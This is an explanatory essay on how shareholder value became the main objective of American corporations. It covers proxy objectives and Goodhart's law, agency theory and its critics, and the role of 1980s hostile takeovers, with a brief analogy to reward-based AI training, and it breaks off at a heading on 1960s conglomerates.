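# How shareholder value became the objective of corporations, and what it implies for AI objectives

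## Corporate objectives, proxies and the period before shareholder value

Shareholder value is the financial worth of a company to the people who own its shares, and in practice most people measure it by the share price. During the 1980s and 1990s, managers of large American companies came to treat it as their main objective. For decades before that, they had described their job as balancing the claims of workers, customers, suppliers, neighbours and investors. The new objective was narrower and less vague, and anyone could look up the share price in a newspaper. AI developers face a related choice because they too must often pick a number to stand in for what people want. The corporate case offers several decades of experience with using such a number.

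### Who controls a public corporation

A corporation is a legal person that can own property, borrow, sue, and outlive its founders. A public corporation sells shares that anyone may buy and resell on a stock exchange. If the company fails, its shareholders lose only what they paid for their shares. *The American Corporation* (Gomory and Sylla, 2013) traces much of the early growth of the United States to this arrangement, which let many investors pool their money in ventures too large for a single owner or a partnership.

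Shareholders vote to elect a board of directors and to approve a few large decisions, such as mergers. The directors hire and dismiss the chief executive, set the pay of top managers and are supposed to supervise them. The managers decide nearly everything else, including what to make, what to charge, whom to hire and which factories to close.

Shareholders are formally at the top of a corporation, but a large company may have hundreds of thousands of them. The legal scholar Lynn Stout observed in *On the Rise of Shareholder Primacy, Signs of Its Fall* that an owner with a tiny fraction of the shares has little reason to follow the firm closely or even to vote. This separation of ownership from control, which Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means described in a famous 1932 book, left open what managers would aim for.

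### Targets and proxies

Suppose a parent wants a healthy, well-read child and pays the child a dollar for every book finished. The healthy, well-read child is the *target*, which is what the people setting an objective actually want. The number of books finished is the *proxy objective*, a measurable quantity that someone pursues in place of the target. The child is the *optimizer*, which can be any person, organization or program that chooses actions to raise a given measure. The objective is *misspecified* because it leaves out or misweighs part of the target, so pursuing it hard can do harm. Many AI systems learn in a similar way. A program scores each attempt at a task with a number, called the reward, and training adjusts the system to make higher-scoring behaviour more likely.

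Before the parent offered any money, the number of books was a fair sign of how well the child read. Afterwards it is a worse one. This is Goodhart's law, which takes its name from the British economist Charles Goodhart: a measure becomes less reliable once people aim at it. (Researchers have since given it mathematical form.)

The child may game the measure by picking the thinnest books or turning pages without reading them, so the count rises but the reading doesn't improve. Or the child may actually read more, and read better, but give up sport and sleep to do it. The measure then reflects a real gain, while something it omits gets worse. These problems need different remedies. A parent can catch gaming by asking questions about each book, but this won't help with the lost sleep, because the count is already accurate and doesn't include sleep.

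Companies can fail in both ways. An executive who books next year's sales in December games the profit figure, and a good auditor may notice. A factory that saves money by dumping its waste in a river earns a real profit, and its accounts are accurate.

### From social welfare to quarterly earnings

Corporate objectives are better seen as a chain than as a single goal. The chain starts from social welfare, and each later objective is a proxy for the one before it. Arguments about what companies are for often conflate profit, earnings per share, the share price, the long-run value of the firm and the welfare of shareholders.

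| Measure | What it is | What drops out at this link |
|---|---|---|
| Social welfare | How well everyone fares, now and later | |
| Shareholder welfare | How well the shareholders fare by their own lights, as people who also work, shop and breathe | Everyone who owns no shares, except so far as shareholders care about them |
| Long-run firm value | Today's worth of all the cash the company will ever pay its shareholders | Whatever shareholders care about besides money from this company |
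| Share price | What buyers pay for one share today | Whatever buyers do not know or misjudge |
| Profit | Revenue minus costs over a period, usually a year | Most of what the company does now that will pay off, or cost, later |
| Quarterly earnings per share | Three months' profit divided by the number of shares | The rest of the year, and the size of the total, since a smaller number of shares also raises the figure |

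"Today's worth" means that money due later counts for less. If investors require a return of 8% a year, a dollar due in ten years is worth about 46 cents now.

The link between shareholder welfare and firm value is the easiest to overlook because both concern the same people. Hart and Zingales (2017), in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, distinguish the two by asking why someone who would spend $100 of their own money to prevent $120 of pollution would not want a company they partly own to do the same. Shareholders may also have interests in a company beyond the value of their shares. A General Motors shareholder who buys its cars may prefer low prices to high profits, and one who works there may prefer high wages.

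In Hart and Zingales's model, a company chooses between a clean method and a dirty one. For example, the clean method might earn $100 million, while the dirty one earns $110 million and does $30 million of damage to outsiders. The dirty method gives the higher firm value, but the clean one is better for society, by $100 million to $80 million. Now suppose the shareholders vote, and a shareholder puts a weight of λ, between 0 and 1, on a dollar of damage to others. That shareholder votes for clean if 100 is greater than 110 − 30λ, which means λ is above one third. Shareholders who care about strangers half as much as about themselves would therefore choose clean, but a board that maximized firm value on their behalf would choose dirty. The share price would not reflect their preference either, because Hart and Zingales assume that people feel responsible only for choices they take part in.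 The same shareholder will pay full price for shares in a dirty company if somebody else made the decision.

The economist Milton Friedman replied that companies should earn what they can and leave good works to their shareholders, who can give the money to causes they choose. Hart and Zingales accept this for charitable gifts, where a shareholder's dollar does as much good as the company's. They reject it where the same process produces both profit and damage and nobody can cheaply undo the harm. In the example, the extra $10 million will not undo $30 million of damage. They concede that ethical aims are hard to quantify and that a manager given the broader goal can pass off self-interest as one of them. The lower links omit more but are much easier to check, which reduces this danger and explains much of their appeal.

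### The managerial decades

For about thirty years after the Second World War, the managers of large American companies worked with little interference from shareholders or directors. Cheffins (2015), in *Corporate Governance since the Managerial Capitalism Era*, describes boards that rarely asked probing questions and considered dismissing a chief executive only in a crisis. In 1960 the chairman of one manufacturer complained to the *Wall Street Journal* that too many boards spent most of their time "talking about shooting, fishing, and women." Small investors held most of the shares and lacked both the desire and the skill to intervene. Companies also had little need to please financiers, because they paid for much of their expansion out of retained profits.

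*The End of Managerial Ideology* (Englander and Kaufman, 2004) argues that the managers who had this freedom saw themselves as neutral experts. Their job was to broker a settlement that each group of stakeholders could accept, though it maximized nothing for any of them. On this view, salaried managers could be impartial because, unlike a founding family or a big investor, they had no stake in the outcome. Their pay came to fit this role as stock options, which companies had used mainly to spare executives income tax, fell from 36% of the top executive's after-tax pay in 1955–63 to 12% in 1970–73.

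John (2021), in *After Managerial Capitalism*, finds that lawmakers and journalists of the period agreed with business leaders that the largest corporations had obligations to employees, customers and the places where they operated. As late as 1981, the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, called on companies to weigh the effects of all their decisions "on each of the corporation's constituents."

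It is harder to say how far companies' practice matched their talk of duties beyond profit. Profit never stopped mattering, and *Stop Blaming Milton Friedman!* (Cheffins, 2021) shows that around 1970 most people already took profit-making to be a core task of any company. Some executives went further and treated profit as evidence that a company was meeting its other duties. In 1958, according to Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *The Goals of a Business Society*, a student who had listened to several executives of the oil company Socony Mobil took them to mean that a firm with large long-run profits was probably meeting its responsibilities to society. The student asked one of them what assurance anybody had that this was true, and so questioned the use of profit as a proxy for social responsibility before shareholder value was in fashion.

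Balancing stakeholders' interests also cost companies little at the time. Foreign competition was slight, a few firms dominated many industries, and regulators set prices in others, so a company could raise wages and pass the cost to its customers. Unions were strong enough to insist on such raises. The economist J. K. Galbraith credited big labour and big government, as "countervailing powers", with restraining managers. If he was right, stakeholders owed much of what they got to their own bargaining strength.

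The creed also gave nobody a way to tell whether a manager had balanced competing interests well or badly. A manager who answers to five groups can explain a disappointment to one of them by pointing to the other four. The economist Edward Mason warned in 1959 of the "independence of corporate management from any well-defined responsibility to anyone." Executives bought aeroplanes and lavish headquarters, and in the 1960s they assembled conglomerates of unrelated businesses, many of which their successors broke up in the 1980s. Still, Eugene Rostow, dean of Yale Law School, summed up enlightened opinion in 1959 when he wrote that "the system may be illogical, but it works." The economy was booming and shareholders were doing well.

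### The troubles of the 1970s

The postwar corporate system then began to work less well. Container ships made it cheap to send goods across an ocean, and Japanese manufacturers used them to sell Americans better cars and electronics. Gomory and Sylla find that American industry, used to easy success, was slow to respond. The 1973 oil embargo added to inflation, which persisted even as unemployment rose, a combination economists called stagflation.

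Scandals also contributed to public distrust of corporations. The Penn Central railway collapsed in 1970, in what was then the country's largest bankruptcy, and one of its directors admitted that the board had been little more than a rubber stamp. By 1976 the Watergate prosecutors had won cases against nearly twenty companies for breaking campaign finance law, and dozens of others had made illegal or dubious payments abroad without their outside directors' knowledge. Bell (1971), in *The corporation and society in the 1970's*, already saw a marked change in public attitudes since the calm of the late 1950s. By 1980 the chairman of the SEC, the federal agency that regulates the stock market, was warning of a growing sense that business "focuses on its own narrow objectives." The public seems to have seen little evidence that corporations were balancing competing interests.

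Profits fell as well. *Is the Rate of Profit Falling?* (Feldstein and Summers, 1977) estimated that non-financial corporations earned an average pre-tax return on capital of 11.7% a year in the 1960s and 7.9% in 1970–76, with a low of 6.4% in 1974. After allowing for the weak economy, it found no sign of a lasting decline. With later data, *The Effective Tax Rate and the Pretax Rate of Return* (Feldstein, Poterba and Dicks-Mireaux) still found a modest decline of 1 to 1.5 percentage points between the 1960s and the 1970s after adjusting for the business cycle.

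Shareholders' returns did collapse. Brainard, Shoven and Weiss (1980), in *The Financial Valuation of the Return to Capital*, calculated that shares returned 4.7% a year from 1968 to 1979, including dividends, while consumer prices rose 7.0% a year. Over the previous nine years, shares had returned 9.3% a year and prices had risen 2.1%. They found no other ten-year period as bad, even during the Great Depression.

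Those returns are an unreliable measure of the managers' performance, because most of the damage came from a fall in share prices relative to earnings. According to *How Inflation Risk and Corporate Profitability Affect Common Stock Returns*, the earnings per share of 400 large companies grew by 7.5% a year from 1966 to 1981, slightly faster than inflation, but the inflation-adjusted value of their shares fell by about half, so investors were paying about half as much for each dollar of earnings. Brainard and colleagues saw the same gap opening and called it unexplained. Cheffins makes a stronger criticism of the managers. He thinks they probably paid too little attention during their sheltered years to costs, new products and what customers had begun to want.

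Few of the reformers of the 1970s proposed to put shareholders first, and in Cheffins's account shareholders were an afterthought in most discussions of reform. The SEC pressed companies to appoint more outside directors and set up audit committees. A 1980 bill, the Corporate Democracy Act, would have given directors explicit responsibilities to employees, the environment and local communities, but it made no progress after Ronald Reagan won the presidency that November. The idea that prevailed was agency theory, which came from economists. In this theory, managers are hired by the owners but have different interests, which provided a reason to hold managers accountable for a single number.

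## The argument for a single objective

Agency theory by itself implies only that hired managers will not always do what their employers want. The conclusion that a company should have one objective, and that this objective should be shareholder value, requires further premises. Several writers supplied them over about thirty years, and the combined argument is as follows.

1. A company pays its shareholders last, after workers, suppliers and lenders, so shareholders bear the gains and losses at the margin.
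2. Contracts and the law protect everyone else.
3. The share price is a good estimate of the company's future profits.
4. Nobody can hold a manager to several objectives at once, because the manager can excuse a failure on one as a sacrifice for another.

If all four are true, a board that raises the share price makes the company more valuable without making anyone else worse off, and outsiders can check whether it is succeeding.

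Suppose a company takes in $100 million a year and owes $90 million in wages, supplies, rent and interest. The shareholders keep the remaining $10 million. If a better production method brings in another $1 million, they get all of it, and if a careless manager loses $1 million, they bear the whole loss. Economists call shareholders residual claimants. Since the other payments are fixed, anyone who tries to increase the remainder is also trying to increase the total.

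### Friedman's essay

Milton Friedman (1970) makes the political case in a newspaper article, *A Friedman doctrine*. He describes a corporate executive as an employee of the owners, with a duty to run the business as they wish. He says they generally want to make as much money as possible while obeying the law and "ethical custom". If the owners want something else, as the founders of a hospital or a school do, the executive should, in his view, pursue that instead.

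Friedman then argues that an executive with a social responsibility beyond this must sometimes act against the owners' interests, for example by holding down a price to fight inflation, or by cutting pollution more than is profitable or required by law. The executive is then spending other people's money, which comes from shareholders if profits fall, customers if prices rise, or workers if wages fall. Friedman calls this taxation. The executive decides whom to tax, how much and for what purpose, without being elected or subject to the checks that bind a government.

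He also doubted that executives would do it well. Someone who knows how to make and sell a product may know nothing about inflation, and cannot tell whether holding down one price will slow it or just leave customers with more to spend elsewhere.

The essay allows much of what companies call social responsibility. A large employer in a small town may gain by paying for local amenities, because they help attract good workers. Friedman considered such spending sound business and objected only to calling it social responsibility. But he said little about how a manager should recognize an ethical custom, or what to do when custom forbids something legal and profitable, so his argument depends heavily on good laws.

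The doctrine became widely accepted in the 1980s and 1990s. *The case for shareholder-based capitalism* (Owen, 2021) attributes this more to foreign competition and pressure from investors, including the threat of takeover, than to Friedman.

### What a wasted dollar costs the manager

After Friedman described what managers owe the owners, Jensen and Meckling (1976), two economists at the University of Rochester, examined what managers would actually do. Their paper, *Theory of the Firm*, defines an agency relationship as a contract under which a principal engages an agent to perform a service and delegates some decisions to the agent. It divides agency costs into three parts: what the principal spends on monitoring, what the agent spends on guarantees of good behaviour (bonding), and the loss that remains despite both.

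Suppose a founder owns all of a firm worth $10 million and would enjoy having a company jet. The jet would cost the firm $1 million more than it brought in, and the founder values the enjoyment at $300,000. As sole owner, the founder would bear the full $1 million loss, so they don't buy the jet. If the founder sells 90% of the shares but stays on as manager, their share of the loss falls to $100,000. They now buy the jet, and the value of the firm falls to $9 million. In general, a manager who owns a fraction α of the shares will take any perk worth more to them than α times its net cost to the firm. In this example, a stake above 30% would prevent the purchase.

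Jensen and Meckling prove that the founder bears this loss if buyers expect it. Buyers who expect the jet will pay $8.1 million for their shares, which is 90% of $9 million. The founder then has $8.1 million in cash, a remaining stake worth $0.9 million, and a jet worth $0.3 million to them, for a total of $9.3 million. If the founder could convincingly promise not to buy the jet, they would have $10 million, so they have a reason to pay for ways to make the promise believable.

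One way to prevent such purchases is to hire an outside auditor with the power to block them. If the auditor costs $200,000, the firm is worth $9.8 million and the founder ends up $500,000 better off. It makes no difference who pays the auditor, because buyers deduct the cost from what they offer for the shares.

Debt is another remedy, because it lets the founder raise money while selling fewer shares. If the firm borrows $8 million, its shares are worth $2 million, and the founder can sell half of them for $1 million. This raises $9 million in total, more than selling 90% of the shares did. The founder still owns half the shares, so the jet would cost them $500,000. A company can also pay its managers partly in shares, a remedy that Jensen later promoted with the economist Kevin Murphy.

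| What the founder does | Founder's share of the stock | Jet's cost to the founder | Outcome | Founder's total, counting any jet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the whole firm | 100% | $1,000,000 | No jet | $10.0 million |
| Sells 90% | 10% | $100,000 | Jet | $9.3 million |
| Sells 90%, with a $200,000 auditor | 10% | Auditor blocks it | No jet | $9.8 million |
| Borrows $8 million, sells half the shares | 50% | $500,000 | No jet | $10.0 million |

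Debt can also encourage shareholders to take excessive risks. Suppose the firm that owes $8 million can either carry on and be worth $10 million, or bet on a venture that is equally likely to leave it worth $15 million or $3 million. The venture reduces the firm's average value to $9 million, but the shareholders prefer it because, after the debt, it leaves them either $7 million or nothing, an average of $3.5 million, instead of $2 million. The lenders' average falls from $8 million to $5.5 million. Jensen and Meckling compared this to playing poker with borrowed money, and doubted that anyone would lend $100 million to a firm whose owner had put in $10,000. The example also limits the premise about residual claimants, because once a company may fail to pay its debts, its lenders bear some of the losses at the margin. A higher share value can then go with a lower total value for the firm.

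Jensen and Meckling thought conflict over effort was probably more important than conflict over perks such as jets and thick carpets. A manager with a small stake in the firm has less reason to search for profitable ventures or learn a new technology. They also disagreed with Friedman's view that competition would discipline such managers, since a firm can survive if its competitors have agency costs as high as its own.

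Later writers have often cited the paper as an indictment of the public company. Cheffins disagrees, in an argument published in short form by ProMarket, a University of Chicago site. Jensen and Meckling called the public company "an awesome social invention" and did not press for changes to boards, pay or takeovers. They regarded agency costs as an unavoidable part of raising money from other people, and compared calling them waste to complaining that iron ore is not free. They saw a firm as a legal fiction where many people's contracts met, with no more intentions than the wheat market, so they rejected the question of what its objective should be as "seriously misleading".

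Their model also fits a founder selling shares better than it fits General Motors, whose managers own very little of the company. Stulz (2025), in *The Lessons of Michael C. Jensen*, notes that they promised a further paper on large companies with scattered shareholders but never wrote it. Jensen addressed the subject in 1983 with the economist Eugene Fama, and they argued that controlling managers' decisions is mainly the board's job.

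### One score or several

By 2001 Jensen was defending a single corporate objective, arguing that a firm cannot maximize in more than one dimension unless somebody states the tradeoffs between them. Suppose a company can run a factory in two ways. Plan A earns $10 million and employs 100 people, and plan B earns $8 million and employs 150. An instruction to maximize both profit and jobs does not settle the choice. If the company values each extra job at w dollars, plan B is better when 50w is more than $2 million, that is, when w is above $40,000. Once somebody states w, the manager has a single objective, profit plus w times the number of jobs. If nobody does, the manager can choose either plan for private reasons and defend it in public. Jensen concluded that stakeholder theory, by failing to define what counts as better, left managers "unaccountable for their stewardship".

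This is a strong argument for stating the tradeoff, but it does not show that w should be zero, which is the weight shareholder value gives to jobs except where they affect profit. For that, Jensen also needed to claim that raising a company's value benefits society. As Stulz explains, Jensen held that a company that increases its value has turned inputs into something worth more, so society gains too, provided there are no uncompensated effects on outsiders. He measured value as the long-run market value of the whole firm, including its debt, which rules out the $9 million gamble.

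Some critics deny that rational choice requires a single score. In *Toward a Novel Theory of Rational Managerial Deliberation*, Gersel and colleagues propose an account in which a manager can choose rationally among several purposes. Rogge, who draws on the economist Amartya Sen, argues that business people do not make decisions by maximizing one number. Both points are plausible, since most people divide their time between work and family without a formula. But Jensen was also concerned with whether someone else could check the choice. A supervisor who knows the work can judge an employee on several things at once, but a shareholder with a hundred shares in each of thirty companies cannot judge managers that way.

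Shareholder value may also be less definite than its defenders suppose. *Shareholder Value* (Loderer, Roth and colleagues, 2006) calls it, strictly speaking, an ill-defined goal. A shareholder who plans to sell next month and one saving for retirement in thirty years may want different things from the same company. In the paper's worldwide sample of listed firms, those that declared a commitment to shareholders seemed to perform better in share price and operations. This is weak evidence for the goal, because well-run companies may be more likely to make such declarations.

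### Who else bears the risk

In 1999, the legal scholars Margaret Blair and Lynn Stout made the best-known objection to the premise about residual claimants. They started from team production, which the economists Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz had described in 1972. When people make something together and nobody can tell how much each contributed, each is tempted to slack. Alchian and Demsetz proposed appointing a monitor who keeps whatever is left after paying the others.

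Blair and Stout replied that many members of the team put something at risk. An engineer may spend ten years learning a system that no other company uses, and a supplier may build a plant beside its only customer. If the company fails, the engineer's knowledge and the supplier's plant lose much of their value, and no contract will compensate for the loss. Blair and Stout therefore saw the board as a referee to whom all members of the team, including shareholders, have given up control so that none can exploit the others.

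Defenders of shareholder primacy answer that workers and suppliers can renegotiate or leave, whereas shareholders can sell their shares but cannot demand their money back from the company. This is true, but workers and suppliers who have made the kind of investment that Blair and Stout describe cannot leave easily. The defenders' better reply is that it is hard to check whether a board is doing its job. A board that owes something to every member of the team can justify almost any division of the proceeds, as managers could in the 1950s.

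Mehrotra and Morck (2017), in *Governance and Stakeholders*, raise a problem from introductory finance. Suppose shareholders have put $100 million into a company and require a return of 8%, and the company earns $12 million a year. The first $8 million pays for the use of their money. They have no obvious claim to the other $4 million, which may owe more to a founder's idea, the skill of the staff or a town that built the roads. These contributors may have a better case for a share of it than someone who bought stock last week.

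### What contracts and laws leave out

No contract can cover everything that may happen. A worker may move their family across the country on the understanding that good work will lead to promotion, but a court is unlikely to enforce that understanding. People who live downwind of a factory usually have no contract with it and depend on the law for protection.

Friedman answered that the legislature should deal with harms to outsiders. He said that people who found politics too slow had failed to persuade their fellow citizens and now wanted "to attain by undemocratic procedures what they cannot attain by democratic procedures." But companies help write the rules. If lobbying for a weaker pollution law costs less than installing a filter, a manager who follows Friedman's advice has a reason to lobby, unless law or custom forbids it.

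In 2001, Jensen offered a different kind of protection, which he called enlightened value maximization. He wrote that a company cannot maximize its long-term value if it mistreats any important constituency. Workers who feel cheated leave or stop trying, and customers go elsewhere. This argument protects people whose goodwill the company will need again, but it does much less for a town where the company is about to close its last factory.

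### When the price is wrong

Confidence in share prices rests on competition among investors. Anyone who knows that a company will earn more than its price implies can profit by buying the shares, which pushes the price up. Economists call a market efficient when prices already reflect the available information. Jensen's dissertation added to the evidence that markets are efficient. Stulz recounts that it compared more than a hundred mutual funds with the market from 1945 to 1964, adjusting for risk. The average fund did not beat the market, and Jensen found no convincing evidence that any individual fund did.

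But a share price can be wrong even when investors can't reliably profit from the error, if nobody can tell when the price will correct. Mehrotra and Morck note that share valuations move with investors' sentiment. In 1979 the economists Franco Modigliani and Richard Cohn blamed the low share prices of the 1970s on investors' mistakes about inflation. A manager judged by the share price in those years would have looked like a failure almost regardless of what the company did.

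A share price can also be accurate and still be a poor guide to what is good for society. *The Social Value of Shareholder Value* points out that if a company owes its profits to lobbying or to gaming complicated regulations, an accurate share price will include those profits along with any that come from better products.

The most persuasive reply comes from Mehrotra and Morck, who accept much of this. In a summary for the European Corporate Governance Institute, they agree that the correct objective would be to take on every project worth more than it costs and to divide the surplus among those who created it. But nobody can observe whether a board is doing that, so a board with those instructions could serve its own interests instead. They call shareholder value "conceptually problematic but observable" and think it could be the lesser evil.

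This defence works only if a company loses less by pursuing a flawed measure than it would lose to insiders whose performance nobody could measure. Whether it does is an empirical question, and the answer may change over time. By Goodhart's law, the measure is likely to get worse once managers' jobs and pay depend on it.

### What shareholders want

Jensen and Meckling's model assumes that outside owners care about the firm only for its effect on their wealth. Hart and Zingales drop that assumption, as in their comparison of clean and dirty methods, and so dispute Friedman's belief that owners will generally want as much money as possible. They propose letting shareholders vote on company policy and having the funds that hold shares on behalf of savers follow those savers' preferences.

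Friedman had considered something similar in 1970, when activists were urging General Motors shareholders to make the company serve social causes. He objected that some shareholders were trying to make others contribute against their will. A vote does force the minority to contribute. But a rule of always maximizing market value overrides shareholders who would give up some profit to prevent harm, even when they are the majority. Friedman's principle of serving the owners doesn't determine which group should give way, and his objection to unelected taxation is weaker when the people paying have had a vote.

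### A debate declared over

Despite these objections, the law professors Hansmann and Kraakman (2001) concluded in *The End of History for Corporate Law* that shareholder primacy had won. They found a widespread consensus that managers should act exclusively in the economic interests of shareholders. They attributed it partly to the failure of the alternatives, including the American model in which managers balanced competing interests. They thought the ideology "unlikely to be undone" and expected it to push the major legal systems towards similar rules.

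A consensus among lawyers, officials and business leaders shows which view had prevailed, but it leaves Blair and Stout's argument unanswered. The consensus was also less settled than Hansmann and Kraakman's title suggested. Welsh, Spender and colleagues (2014), in *The end of the 'End of History for Corporate Law'?*, argue that the theory does not fit the way corporate law has changed and that the stakeholder model remains important. In 2012, Hansmann and Kraakman themselves described their title as "hyperbolic" and their text as somewhat more moderate.

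### Did Jensen recant?

Jensen died in 2024, and several accounts report that he had turned against his own ideas. According to the *New York Times* obituary, he acknowledged that his ideas had "spiraled out of control." The journalist Adrian Wooldridge wrote that Jensen underwent "the equivalent of a religious conversion" in the late 1990s. Nicholas Lemann's book *Transaction Man* did much to spread the view that Jensen had changed his mind.

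Stulz, an admirer of Jensen's work, argues that no such conversion took place. In the 2001 paper, Jensen kept value maximization as the way to judge a company and warned that stakeholder theory "plays into the hands of special interests". He added that this measure does not give managers a strategy. Announcing that they will maximize value inspires no one, and they need some other vision to achieve it. In his late work on "integrity", which can sound like moral repentance, Jensen used the word to mean being whole and in working order. A car with a flat tyre lacked integrity in this sense.

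Stulz does concede that Jensen's view changed in one respect. In 2001 Jensen wrote that investors cannot immediately know everything managers are doing or could do, and that directors must therefore sometimes resist pressure from the market. A few years later he warned about the damage overvalued shares can do. Stulz suspects that a younger Jensen would have worried that managers who claimed to know better than the market were protecting themselves.

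Cheffins finds an earlier and larger reversal, in which Jensen went from admiring public companies in 1976 to thinking American corporate governance was deeply flawed in the 1990s. So Jensen changed his mind about how well companies served their shareholders, and later about how far to trust the share price. On the evidence Stulz presents, Jensen did not give up the objective.

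## Hostile takeovers and the threat of losing control

In 1980, a chief executive who disagreed with Friedman and Jensen could safely ignore them. By 1985, one who neglected the share price risked being dismissed after a hostile takeover, in which a bidder offers to buy shares directly from the shareholders without the directors' consent. A bidder who gathers enough votes can replace the board and dismiss the managers.

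### From a low share price to a bid

In 1965, the legal scholar Henry Manne responded to Berle and Means's work on the separation of ownership from control by explaining how takeovers could discipline managers. According to a summary by FEE, a free-market foundation, Manne argued that when managers pursue their own goals at the expense of profit, the share price falls, which gives someone a reason to take over the firm and replace them. Instead of monitoring managers, small shareholders can simply sell their shares to a buyer, who gains both the power to change the management and a large stake in the result. Manne called this the market for corporate control. His argument assumes that share prices closely follow how well managers do their jobs.

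In a hypothetical 1980s bid, a company has 10 million shares trading at $60, so the stock market values it at $600 million. A bidder thinks it would be worth $100 a share, or $1 billion, if new managers sold a weak division and shrank the head office. The bidder offers $80 a share, or $800 million, using $100 million of its own money and borrowing the other $700 million.

Shareholders who expect the price to drop back to $60 if the bid fails have good reason to accept. The bidder then replaces the directors, carries out the plan, and repays the lenders from the sale of the division and the company's own cash. If the company turns out to be worth $1 billion, the bidder has $300 million left after the debt and has tripled its money, ignoring interest and fees. If the new managers do no better than the old ones, the bidder loses its $100 million and the lenders lose another $100 million.

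Bidders usually kept much less of the gain than this. Shareholders who expect the $100 value can hold out for more than $80, and a rival may offer $90. Bhagat, Shleifer and Vishny (1990), in *Hostile Takeovers in the 1980s*, studied all 62 hostile contests of 1984–86 with a price of at least $50 million. In the 30 cases where they could measure the effect on the bidder's shareholders, those shareholders lost an average of $15 million, less than 1% of the average purchase price of $1.74 billion. Nearly all the gains went to the target's shareholders.

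### Companies that never received a bid

A similar company might also trade at $60 a share and be worth $100 under better management, but not yet have received a bid. If bidders must pay a premium of one third, as in the example, its managers can protect themselves by getting the share price up to $75. A bid would then cost $100 a share and leave no profit.

Executives have strong reasons to avoid becoming a takeover target. Of the 62 targets that Bhagat and colleagues studied, 29 were bought by a hostile bidder, 21 sold themselves to a "white knight", a buyer the directors preferred, and only 12 stayed independent. A white knight could also make deep cuts. After the investor Laurence Tisch rescued the broadcaster CBS, he dismissed hundreds of employees and sold several divisions. Even a 3% chance of a bid each year gives a chief executive about a one in four chance of facing one over ten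 years.

The example also shows two weaknesses in the threat. First, managers who raise the share price to $75 are safe even though the company could be worth another $25 a share, so takeovers limit waste without eliminating it. Second, a low share price exposes managers to a takeover whatever the reason for it. If a well-run company is worth $100 a share but investors misjudge it and pay $60, a bidder can profit without improving anything, so the company's managers need to raise the share price as urgently as bad managers do.

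Johnston (2025), in *The Dawn of Shareholder Value*, finds that hostile bids appeared in Britain a generation earlier, in 1952, after changes in company law made it easier to remove directors. Bidders looked for companies whose accounts undervalued their land and buildings, took control, and sold the property to pay for the next bid. By 1954, long before agency theory existed, British officials recognized that companies were raising dividends and selling assets to keep bidders away, even though most British opinion still held that managers owed duties to workers and the community as well as to investors. Historians disagree about when the government came to accept such bids, and some put it in 1959 or later.

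### What made large companies vulnerable

American companies had known about hostile bids since the 1950s, but the largest companies had seemed too expensive to buy. That changed when bidders began to raise money with junk bonds, which pay high interest because the borrower has a high risk of defaulting. By 1988, *Newsweek* was reporting that few companies were off limits, "no matter how big or venerable". According to the SEC Historical Society, the value of all corporate acquisitions, including friendly ones, rose from $43 billion in 1979 to $246 billion in 1988.

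The law also became more favourable to bidders. Many states had passed laws that allowed officials to delay or block a takeover, but in 1982 the Supreme Court struck down the Illinois law in *Edgar v. MITE*, which put similar laws elsewhere in doubt. The government relaxed antitrust enforcement, so companies could buy competitors in deals it would once have blocked. John Shad, the chairman of the SEC, tolerated hostile bids, and Congress considered new limits on them in 1984 but passed none.

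Many companies were also tempting targets. Share prices had fallen far behind earnings during the 1970s, and the parts of a conglomerate were often worth more separately than the whole. Morck, Shleifer and Vishny found that officers of hostile targets owned less of their companies' stock than officers of large firms usually did, and that founding families were less likely to run these companies. This fits Jensen and Meckling's model, in which managers with small stakes waste more. Morck, Shleifer and Vishny also found that the market valued hostile targets low compared with other firms in their industries. This fits Manne's theory, but low valuations would also attract bidders if investors had simply made a mistake.

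### The spread of a phrase

The term "shareholder value" became common in the business press at about the same time. Cheffins cites a count that the sociologist Johan Heilbron and colleagues made of *Wall Street Journal* articles. *Reconsidering the Rise of ‘Shareholder Value’ in the United States, 1960-2000* (Taylor, 2015) gives their figures for 1988 and 1989.

| Year | *Wall Street Journal* articles using "shareholder value" |
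|---|---|
| 1980–82 | 10 in three years |
| 1983 | 13 |
| 1984 | 26 |
| 1985 | 76 |
| 1986 | 113 |
| 1988 | More than 200 |
| 1989 | More than 200 |

Journalists wrote those articles, so Taylor searched companies' annual reports for the phrase and variants such as "stockholder value". The year 1983 was the first in which more than two companies in his database used it. Cheffins, drawing on Taylor, reports that over 50 companies did so within two years, but Taylor does not make clear what that figure counts.

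Cheffins also writes that 30% of public companies used the phrase by 1989, whereas Taylor concludes that its use was not widespread until the 1990s. Both are describing Taylor's database, in which the share of companies that used the phrase rose quickly from 1983 to 1987, stayed at about 30% until 1993, and was at least 40% for the rest of the decade. So the phrase was well established in the late 1980s, but most companies still did not use it in their annual reports.

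A company's language is also an unreliable guide to its behaviour. Coca-Cola printed on the cover of its 1984 report that increasing shareholder value was "the objective driving this enterprise." General Electric, which many writers treat as a model of shareholder value, first used the phrase in 1994 but had been buying back its own shares since 1978. Johnson & Johnson had a written creed that put shareholders last, after customers, employees and communities. Taylor found that payments to shareholders began to rise at both General Electric and Johnson & Johnson before the phrase appeared. He concludes that adopting the phrase probably made little difference to the three companies' performance. Three companies are too few to generalise from, but they show that the counts may date some changes in behaviour too late.

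### Takeovers or Friedman's essay

Cheffins uses this timing to argue that hostile takeovers, rather than Friedman's essay, changed managers' priorities. If the essay had been decisive, managers should have changed their minds soon after 1970. Instead, a 1971 *Wall Street Journal* article described Friedman's answer as "rapidly becoming an anachronism". In 1983, two Harvard professors published interviews with the top executives of a dozen leading companies. They found that the executives cared most about their company's survival and that none was very concerned about its current stock price.

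A year later, the *New York Times* reported a "renewed emphasis" on share prices and stressed fear of an unwelcome bid as the reason. In 1985 *Business Week* told managers that only a company selling for close to its full value was safe, and described companies buying back shares and reorganizing their balance sheets to reach that price. The head of Procter & Gamble complained in 1987 that takeovers had made immediate shareholder value "appear to be the basic purpose of a business enterprise". These accounts describe managers under pressure, which supports Cheffins's view that fear influenced them more than persuasion did.

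Timing also makes agency theory an unlikely first cause. Taylor reports that articles in the *Journal of Financial Economics*, where Jensen and Meckling had published their paper, cited it no more than three times in any year before 1987, and by then the phrase was already spreading through the press. Big investors such as pension funds are another possible cause, because they owned a growing share of the market, but Cheffins notes that they mostly stayed out of companies' affairs until the 1990s.

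This is a convincing argument that one newspaper essay did not convert American managers, but it is less convincing against the influence of economists in general, because ideas can affect what bidders are allowed to do. The SEC Historical Society points out that legal scholars who trusted markets made takeovers intellectually respectable, and Jensen defended them in newspapers and the *Harvard Business Review*. Congress and the SEC might have restricted hostile bids sooner if respected academics had not described them as good for the economy.

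### The conglomerates of the 1960s

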